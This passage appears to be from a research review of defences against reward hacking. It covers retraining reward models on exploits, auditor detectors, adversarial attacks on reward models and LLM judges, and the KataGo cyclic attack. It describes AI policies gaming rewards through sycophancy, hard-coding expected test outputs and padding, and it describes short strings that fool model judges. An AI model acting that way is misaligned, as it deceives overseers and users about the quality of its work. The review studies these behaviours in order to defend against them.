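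Pathmanathan and Huang then compared two ways of using the new pairs on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A reward model trained from scratch on the combined data ranked 67.0% of ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the original, a difference of about nine of 512 pairs. But when they continued training the original reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised that only to 52.3%.

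The collapse is severe overfitting to a narrow dataset, but the reward model did not necessarily memorize individual pairs. It may have learned a rule that works for the altered responses and fails elsewhere. Developers who retrain a reward model on its latest exploits should keep the original comparisons in the training data.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tested whether the fully retrained reward model coped with four changes to the test responses: padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings. On average its accuracy fell less than the original model's, but it did slightly worse with capitalization. This comes close to a held-out attack test, because a different language model made the changes. However, the published examples of REFORM's training exploits contain strange capitalization, misspellings and wordy refusals, so most of these changes were not new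 to the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang ran one round of attack and retraining, did not attack the retrained model again, and do not claim that it is universally robust.

### Retraining compared with a separate detector

Retraining asks one score to measure quality and detect exploits at the same time. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the Auditor. It reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. An attacker, the Hacker, learns to get high scores while keeping A high, and the Auditor learns from the Hacker's latest exploits. In the subsequent policy training, the reward is

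R(x, y) · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. A response that scores 10 earns 8.1 if A is 0.9 and γ is 2, but only 0.4 if A is 0.2.

A control experiment drops the Auditor and only retrains the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. Code gaming is the rate at which it cheats on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the expected test outputs.

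| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker's exploits | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Response length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |

Retraining undid 73% of the rise in sycophancy and 79% of the rise in length, but only 46% of the rise in code gaming. It also lowered helpfulness by almost 9 points, while the Auditor lowered it by less than 1. The Hacker's exploits were more useful than Adv-RM's for reducing all three behaviours. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to Adv-RM's reliance on disagreement between reward models, which fails when both have learned the same bias from the same data.

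Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". The numbers are compatible with that, but the code-gaming rate counts every way of cheating together, so the remaining 32.3% could be new exploits or old ones that the reward model never learned to penalize. They don't update the Auditor during policy training either. Its advantage may come from having trained against a Hacker that kept adapting, or from being able to cancel a reward outright.

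The Auditor also trains on a store of up to 1,000 old exploits so that it does not forget them as the Hacker changes tactics. An exploit enters the store only if the Auditor misses it, and leaves once the store is full and the Auditor detects it easily. Cutting the store to 250 raised code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7%. Doubling it to 2,000 changed little, whereas extra exploits did harm in Adv-RM. The difference may be that the store held only exploits that the Auditor still had trouble detecting. The comparison is loose, since the Auditor is a detector and Adv-RM trains a reward model.

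### Transfer between kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues also ran a held-out attack test, in which they trained the Auditor on one behaviour and tested it on the others. The starting rates in this experiment match those of an older model, Llama-2-7B.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Response length, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
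| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained only on sycophancy shortened responses almost as much as one trained on length, and an Auditor trained only on length reduced sycophancy almost as much as one trained on sycophancy. Training transferred far better between these behaviours than it did in the image experiments, where a network trained on rotated images had no resistance to small changes in colour values. Training on all three behaviours together was almost as effective as training on each alone.

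Transfer to and from code gaming is less convincing. Any method that weakens the reward signal will reduce exploitation somewhat, so a KL penalty is a fair comparison. On Llama-2-7B, a KL penalty reduced code gaming to 47.9%, slightly further than either Auditor trained on another behaviour did. The Auditor trained on code gaming did only a little better than the KL penalty on sycophancy (54.8% against 57.6%) and length (246 tokens against 271).

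Exploitation itself transferred more readily. Training a Hacker only to cheat at programming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. An attacker trained on one kind of task may therefore also produce other kinds of exploits, which would help with the lack of variety in Adv-RM.

These results concern a detector, and nobody ran the same test on the reward model retrained on exploits. They show that a reward model's activations contain information about exploits that is common to sycophancy and excessive length. It is still unknown whether retraining on preference pairs would teach the reward model to use that information in its score.

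### Errors that become harder during training

Adv-RM fully trains an attacker, then fully trains a reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) switches between the two after every five updates, which makes its method closer to adversarial training on images. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. The attacker is a generator trained to turn a correct step of a mathematics solution into a wrong one that the reward model accepts. Its reward is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model rejects the wrong step and −1 if the step is still correct.

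An automatic checker tests whether the altered step is wrong by comparing its formulas, numbers and logic with the original. This is possible because mathematics problems come with reference solutions, and it avoids the labelling costs of open-ended responses. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the reward model keeps training on old mistakes.

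The errors became subtler over time. In one problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule of the game. By update 3,000 it calculated two probabilities correctly but took their plain average instead of the weighted average the problem required. As the reward model learned to catch simple errors, the generator moved on to others, which is what developers hope a retraining loop will produce.

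Juneja and colleagues used the finished reward model to guide four language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier process reward model, although a simple average of the individual results in their tables gives 2.3. On average, the adversarially trained reward model was 0.9 points worse on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, but 5.2 points better on OlympiadBench, which differs from them. If it had memorized its training errors, it should have done better on MATH500 and worse on OlympiadBench.

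It also did better as a reward for policy training. A 12-billion-parameter model trained against it reached 58.6% on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam problems, compared with 51.6% for a model trained against the earlier reward model. An adaptation of Adv-RM did worse at guiding solutions, averaging 76% with the largest language model, compared with 83% for the new method. Juneja and colleagues had to adapt Adv-RM from whole responses to single steps and use different data, so the gap can't be attributed only to the difference between fast and slow alternation.

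The reward model still missed some kinds of error. It accepted one solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series that does not alternate, and another that used an inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors, perhaps because it was too small. In their experiments, a larger generator did help more than a larger reward model. The evidence fits a reward model that generalizes well to new problems but only partly to kinds of error the generator did not find. Juneja and colleagues did not train a new generator against the finished reward model to see what else it would miss.

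### New exploits after retraining

The most direct evidence on whether other exploits replace the old ones comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, mainly corrects the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller language model checks every new response against the list, and the policy's reward becomes

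reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained policies with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and short stories. With the reward model alone, the counselling policy's rating on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37, while its reward kept rising. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". The story-writing policy used the word "galactic" in almost every story. With the evolving penalties, the counselling rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

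The method found 20 bad habits in the counselling run, with new ones appearing throughout training and the last at step 187. Once penalized, rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while common ones persisted at low rates. Some later habits are close variants of earlier ones, such as another way of explaining an exercise at too much length, so there are fewer than 20 distinct exploits.

They then used the list to retrain the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 new pairs to about 30,000 original comparisons. Each new pair contained a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty and a reply that triggered at least one. The new reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a policy against it without penalties, the benchmark rating again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

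Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the original 20, but at least five closely match old ones: two concern asking several questions at once, two concern repeating the patient's words before a question, and one concerns explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion at length. Retraining on thousands of examples had therefore not fully removed even the habits it targeted.

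Other entries are new, and one is nearly the reverse of the old problem. Most of the original penalties were for padding, but after retraining, the policy sometimes ended a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon." The retraining pairs may have taught the reward model to score shorter replies higher, which would have replaced one exploit with another.

The difference between the lists is not strong evidence by itself that retraining shifted the exploits. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize in longer simulated conversations with the original reward model, the resulting list only partly matched the first, so lists can differ between runs without any retraining. Some of the labels are also debatable, because a habit such as opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply and becomes a flaw only when repeated. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot learn that distinction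 from a pair labeled this way.

Exploitation clearly returned, but the experiment does not show whether it returned more slowly. Baldo and colleagues did not report how many more steps, if any, it took for quality to decline with the retrained reward model. Adv-RM showed its clearest improvement on this measure.

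## Reward models tested on attacks absent from their training

Testing a reward model on attacks left out of its training measures how much training against some attacks protects it against others. In such tests, training against one type of attack usually protects the model well against that type, partly against similar types, and sometimes hardly at all against others. Baldo and colleagues found that exploitation returned after they retrained their reward model, but their result cannot measure this effect because they had not deliberately left any exploits out of training.

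### An example with four exploit families

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four families of exploit each succeed against a reward model 80% of the time: missing punctuation, random text, repetition of the prompt, and made-up citations. Developers retrain the reward model on every family except made-up citations. On new prompts, each family in the training data now succeeds only 5% of the time. To see how much protection carried over, they divide the reduction for made-up citations by the reduction for the other families:

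(80 − 76) / (80 − 5) ≈ 0.05 if made-up citations still succeed 76% of the time

(80 − 30) / (80 − 5) ≈ 0.67 if they succeed 30% of the time

A ratio of 0.05 suggests that the reward model learned a separate rule for each family in its training data, and that these rules give almost no protection against made-up citations. The model handles new prompts, so it did not just memorize responses. The average attack success rate over all four families would fall from 80% to about 23%, but a policy could still exploit the reward model by switching to made-up citations.

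The ratio of 0.67 means that most of the protection carried over, so the reward model probably learned something that applies to all four families, such as that these responses don't help the user. Citations may instead have happened to resemble one of the other families. Developers can check by repeating the experiment with a different family left out each time.

These reward models would still need to be tested against a fresh attacker. An exploit that works 30% of the time is useful to a policy that makes many attempts. If ten variants each have an independent 30% chance of working, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, and reinforcement learning then makes that variant more common. The policy may also find another family of exploits that nobody thought to include.

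### Five training methods and four attacks

Tamber and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on reward models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and kept only prompts where every model they evaluated ranked the chosen response highest before any attack. They used four types of attack:

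- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score.
- Language-model-guided swaps replace words with others that a separate language model considers plausible in context.
- Inserted sentences add an unrelated sentence to a response.

The three editing attacks had up to 512 steps to make a rejected response outscore the chosen one. The sentence-insertion attack had an easier goal, since it only had to raise the chosen response's score.

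Three of the training methods used simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or inserted sentences to make an altered copy y′ of each response y. The penalty for a copy that outscored its original was

w · max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

where w sets the strength of the training. A fourth method perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Tamber and colleagues call this PGD training, although it takes only one gradient step from a random start. The fifth method trained the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They also combined every method except paraphrasing.

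The table shows how often each attack succeeded after medium-strength training, the strength chosen for its low validation loss. The numbers in parentheses are average editing steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
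| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

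### How far the protection transferred

Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success of that attack by 27.0 percentage points. It reduced the success of simple edits by 19.6 points (a transfer ratio of 0.73), but reduced the success of language-model-guided swaps by only 2.3 points (a ratio of 0.09). This is probably because gradient-guided swaps and simple edits both garble the response, while language-model-guided swaps leave it fairly readable. A reward model that has learned to penalize garbled text gains little protection against attacks that leave the text readable.

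The success rates understate how well the robustness transfers, because 512 steps are enough for most attacks to succeed eventually. Language-model-guided swaps still nearly always succeeded against a reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps, but they needed an average of 76 steps, up from 49 against the ordinary reward model. Stronger training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps to 42.0% and that of language-model-guided swaps to 89.7%, and the language-model-guided attack needed 140 steps on average.

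Some of the remaining successes may not be errors by the reward model, because a language model's replacements can change what a response means. In one published example, the attack edited the ending of a set of harmful instructions to warn that the content was dangerous and illegal. A reward model should raise its score for that change. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a test with single edits, where many of the score increases may have been reasonable. Human judgments of the edited responses would show how much of the 97.0% is real exploitation.

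Training on embedding perturbations did not reliably protect against inserted sentences. The attack's success rate fell from 2.33% to 1.99% with medium-strength training but rose to about 4% with weaker or stronger training. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and protected against all three editing attacks better than training on embedding perturbations did. This transfer may be specific to reward models. In rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

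Combined training gave the broadest protection, but its training data included three of the four attacks in the table. Only language-model-guided swaps were new to it, and they still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they needed 83 steps instead of 49. The broader protection therefore came mostly from training on more of the attacks used in the evaluation, as it did for image classifiers trained on several types of perturbation.

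Ordinary preference data may improve robustness as much as any of these methods. Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which other researchers had trained on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version resisted language-model-guided swaps better than the combined model did, though the swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time and needed 180 steps. But the 8-billion-parameter version was less robust than the smaller one to every attack, so neither more data nor a larger model guarantees robustness.

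### Policy training and validation loss

None of the four attacks behaves quite like a policy, which writes whole responses. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models of the same size, some with combined adversarial training and some without. Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts.

With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policy trained against the strongly adversarially trained reward model won 46.5% of its comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary one, lost 42.5%, and tied the rest. With a coefficient of 0.02, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. The advantage was statistically significant but small, averaging 0.07 and 0.10 points respectively on the judge's scale from −2 to 2. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the original policy.

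This is evidence of protection against an attacker absent from training. It is weaker than the evidence for Adv-RM in one respect, because Tamber and colleagues compared only finished policies and did not measure how long policy training could continue with each reward model before quality declined. The better results could come partly from the smaller drift or from more accurate rankings of ordinary responses, since medium-strength training raised average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%.

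Validation loss on ordinary comparisons, computed without the adversarial penalties, was 0.157 for the ordinary reward model. It fell to 0.154 after medium-strength training but was 0.158 after strong training. The judge found no significant difference between the policies trained against the medium and strong reward models, and both beat the policy trained against the ordinary one. This suggests that the strong reward model had not simply overfitted to the attacks, which should have made its policy worse than the medium one. Its extra robustness may have compensated for slightly worse rankings of ordinary responses.

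Simple overfitting does not easily explain this result, but the result does not rule out robust overfitting in adversarially trained reward models. The differences in loss are tiny, and the experiment varied the strength of the training, not its length. Validation loss on unaltered responses also cannot show whether errors on attacked responses are rising. In image classifiers, clean error does not reveal robust overfitting. Here, the validation loss would have been misleading in the opposite direction, by suggesting that strong adversarial training was worse than none.

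### Training on paraphrases

Paraphrase training did little against the four attacks, but an earlier study found that it transferred well. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the examples in the RewardBench benchmark in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes include typos, repeated translation, extra quotation marks and shortened variable names in code.

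In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong response puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model appears to have learned to depend on the benchmark's format.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on responses with quality ratings s and added a penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

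(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The paraphrase-trained model was trained with α = 10. Paraphrasing was the only kind of change in its training, but the model also became more consistent under the other kinds. On a set of difficult conversations called Chat Hard, those other changes reduced its accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 17.1 points for the ordinary model.

The paraphrase-trained model started from a lower accuracy, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean better rankings after the change. The table compares the two models before and after all the changes, including paraphrasing. All figures are percentages.

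| RewardBench subset | Original text, ordinary model | Original text, paraphrase-trained | Changed text, ordinary model | Changed text, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases shrank the accuracy gap between original and changed text by about 8 points on Chat Hard. Slightly more than half of that came from lower accuracy on the original text, and the rest came from a 3.6-point gain on changed text. The paraphrase-trained model also gained on two other subsets, but on Safety it was less accurate on both original and changed text.

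The better rankings also improved response selection. Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses, and in some tests they trained a policy on the chosen responses. A language-model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

The results probably conflict with those of Tamber and colleagues mostly because the attacks differed. The benchmark applies each change without checking which version would fool the reward model, while a search over hundreds of edits looks for changes that fool that particular model. Wu and colleagues expected such targeted changes to do more damage. The paraphrase penalty may also have differed in strength, since the two studies used different losses and weights. Paraphrase training seems useful against accidental variation in wording, but there is little evidence that it stops an attacker.

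### Short strings that fool model judges

In some reinforcement learning, a language model acts as the judge. It receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and the policy is rewarded if the judge marks the response correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exploit discovered when one such training run collapsed. The policy had stopped answering questions and wrote only short introductions to answers, with one introduction making up 94% of its responses. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

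The researchers then tested judges with ten short strings. Some were punctuation or a blank space, and others were phrases that introduce a solution. The 72-billion-parameter judge from the collapsed run wrongly accepted these strings 66.8% of the time on average.

To train a more robust judge, Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues generated answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it as wrong. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples, after checking that none matched the ten test strings. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any string on any dataset. A judge trained from the same base model without the added sentences accepted them 1.1% of the time on average, and at most 11.5%.

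The protection also covered strings other than introductory sentences. On one set of general questions, the acceptance rate fell from 11.0% to 2.9% for a lone colon and from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space. But most of the overall drop across the ten strings came from ordinary training, which lowered the rate to 1.1% from 12.6% in the base model, although the base model was given different instructions. The added sentences lowered it only from 1.1% to 0.1%.

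Zhao and colleagues also searched for new strings but tried them on GPT-4o, not on Master-RM. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) did test new strings on Master-RM in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Their search uses a judge's own predictions of likely text to find short strings that make it accept wrong answers. Strings found on other judges made Master-RM accept wrong answers on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the dataset, while the original ten worked on almost none.

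The new rates count an attack on a question as successful if any string in a large collection works, so the greater number of attempts explains part of the increase. The weakness is also limited, because Master-RM never accepted a complete but wrong solution with the new strings added. Still, the strings came from searches against other judges, and a search against Master-RM itself could find more that work.

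### The variety of strings in training

Li and colleagues then retrained another judge, Omni-Judge, which is based on a Llama model. Training on strings found with Llama-family models reduced the rate at which those strings made it accept wrong answers from 99.1% to zero. The training did not make the judge more robust to a separate set of strings found with other model families, on which its error rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%.

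Choosing training strings evenly from nine classes, defined by how the strings seemed to work, lowered the error rate on strings from other model families to 10.0%. The error rate was 12.3% on 3,954 newly discovered strings. Both versions drew their strings from the same collection, so the improvement came from variety. This fits the suggestion that Adv-RM stopped benefiting from extra exploits because they were too similar. However, judges based on Qwen models generalized well without the balanced selection.

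Li and colleagues also trained new policies against one of those Qwen-based judges, before and after the judge was retrained, without showing the policies any attack strings. Before retraining, policies collapsed into exploiting the judge in five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another. After retraining, none of the twenty runs collapsed. This is better evidence of robustness than results on any list of strings, but it covers only the kinds of exploit that these policies could find on mathematics problems.

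Filtering out suspicious strings is a less reliable alternative. Li and colleagues removed every string with unusual symbols, role labels or words about the verdict. The remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge on only 1.4% of questions but fooled the larger Qwen judge on 94.5%, because ordinary phrases worked too. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an evaluation in which three methods for detecting attacks on judges missed 40% to 100% of them.

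### RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of exploits that are harder for a person to recognize than garbled text or one-word answers. Its 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses cover 13 patterns, including false authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. In the part on law, policy and compliance, the flawed responses are almost exactly as long as the good ones, so a reward model cannot identify them by length.

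Eight reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs on average, but each had at least one serious weakness. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good response in only 21.4% of pairs where the flawed response had its caveats removed.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues selected the three or four professional patterns on which it did worst and compared two repairs. One was ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of exploits and general preference data. The other, HARVE, edits only the weights w of the last layer, which computes the score w·h from the network's internal representation h of the response. It finds how h differs between flawed and good responses in pairs that the reward model got wrong, then makes w less sensitive to those differences. The table shows averages over the eight models, and its fine-tuning results are for the mixture with more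 general data.

| | Targeted patterns | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% |

HARVE improved results on the targeted patterns by 24 points and on the others by only one, a transfer ratio of about 0.04. Three of the eight models became slightly worse on the untargeted patterns. The ratio for fine-tuning is about 0.3, but that may be too high because the fine-tuning data came from the benchmark's whole training set, which also contains professional patterns outside the targeted group.

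Only the general-purpose patterns were completely absent from both repairs. HARVE transferred somewhat to responses that answer a different question from the one asked, raising average accuracy from 66.8% to 72.5%. It did not transfer to responses whose polished style hides a mistake, where accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the repaired models, and a policy trained that way could learn to use whichever patterns still score highly.

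The proportion of general data used in fine-tuning affected RM-Mistral much more than the other seven reward models. With three general pairs for every exploit pair, fine-tuning raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on the targeted patterns from 67.9% to 84.1% but lowered its accuracy on misleading style from 71.5% to 64.8%. With five general pairs for every exploit pair, its accuracy was 84.5% on the targeted patterns and 76.2% on misleading style.

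## Many rounds of attack and defence in Go and in language models

Testing a reward model on a fixed list of unfamiliar exploits does not show what a new attacker would find. Few reward model experiments test this after many rounds of retraining. The AlpacaFarm simulation ended after four rounds, and Adv-RM stopped after two, when its attacker no longer succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and then trained new attackers against the final version. That version usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the new attackers found variants of the earlier attackers' trick that still worked.

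### The cyclic attack

KataGo is a Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it also searches ahead through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The cyclic attack exploits an error that KataGo makes about groups shaped like a ring:

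1. The attacker places some stones in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, this took more than 100 moves.
4. KataGo considers the ring safe until it is too late, and the attacker captures all of it.

KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside the ring, which an amateur would do almost every time. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which introduced the attack, the attacker loses to amateurs. Yet it won 72% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

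KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that rings are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. A reward model that rewards length without limit makes the same kind of mistake.

### Training on hand-made positions

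KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without any search.

Researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved versions, and the table shows the results. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with KataGo's, most of which went into ordinary self-play.

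| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic attack, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
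| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues summarize the outcome as follows: the defence cut the attacker's win rate to 0%, and further training of the attacker, using 8% of the defence's compute, raised it back to 92%. They do not state how much KataGo searched in those games, so the figures in the table are easier to interpret.

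The gift attack was the only one that did not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position blocked the recapture.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attackers to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker with the larger ring, which took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) on top of an earlier attacker's training. It beat both the updated KataGo and older versions, so the weakness existed before the February update, which didn't fix it.

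### Nine rounds

Tseng and colleagues next tried a more thorough defence, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round they trained the defender on games, 18% against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker further against the new defender. Attackers could run the defender's network on any position but could not see its parameters or gradients. The researchers kept the games from all earlier rounds in the defender's training data, like the pooled comparisons in the AlpacaFarm simulation.

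Each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100% and still lost often with very little search. The defence also left the ninth defender slightly weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play, though still superhuman.

The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of its games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against the ninth defender without using any of the intermediate defenders. One started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring trick. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The other started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91%. Both learned new versions of the cyclic attack, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5% of games.

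### Reading memorization from a grid of results

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender and arranged the win rates in a grid, with a row for each defender and a column for each attacker. Defender 5, for example, had trained on attackers 0 to 4, so its games against them test whether it still handles attacks from its training. Attacker 5 trained against defender 5, so their games are a fresh attacker test. Attackers 6 to 9 came later, so they are held-out attacks for defender 5.

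| Games | Expected if defenders learn each attack separately | Expected if defenders become robust in general | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against earlier attackers | Defender wins | Defender wins | Defender usually won, given enough search |
| Against the attacker trained on this defender | Attacker wins as easily in every round | Attacker needs more compute or wins less | Mixed: attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly, attacker 9 did well |
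| Early defenders against a late attacker, compared with late defenders | No difference | Late defenders do better | Attacker 9 beat every defender |
| Against an attacker from a separate project | No improvement | Improvement in every round | Improvement until round 4, then none |

The first row cannot distinguish memorization from general robustness, yet it is the same measurement a developer makes when retesting a reward model on old exploits. The third row is informative but biased against the late defenders, because attacker 9 was trained specifically to beat defender 9.

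The last row is the best evidence that the defenders' training generalized. The separate attacker was the cyclic one that Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 version. None of the nine defenders had trained against it, yet its win rate fell over the first four rounds, and it won only 5% of games against defender 9. Training on some cyclic attacks did protect against another one, but not against an attacker that trained against the defender itself. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project, concludes too strongly that robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

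The separate attacker's win rate levelled off after round 4 and did not rise again. The counterpart of robust overfitting here would be the defender getting worse against unfamiliar attacks in later rounds, and there is no sign of that.

Attackers 5, 6 and 8 won few games once their defenders searched even 16 positions per move, so a developer might have declared those defenders robust and stopped. But attacker 9 later beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had settled on poor strategies, and two of them also had relatively little training. Adv-RM's rule of stopping when the attack fails could have ended this project at round 5.

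### How much harder the final defender was to beat

With moderate search, nine rounds of training did little to increase the compute needed for an attack. A new attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

With deep search, the defence made the program harder to beat. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days in total to train and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker took 7,337 GPU-days, including the training of all the attackers before it, and won 59%. The two new attackers were winning only about one game in twenty at that depth when they stopped improving.

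The new attackers' failure is weaker evidence than the ninth attacker's success, which proves that a winning strategy existed at 65,536 visits. Attack training is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the new attackers may have stopped training just before a similar jump.

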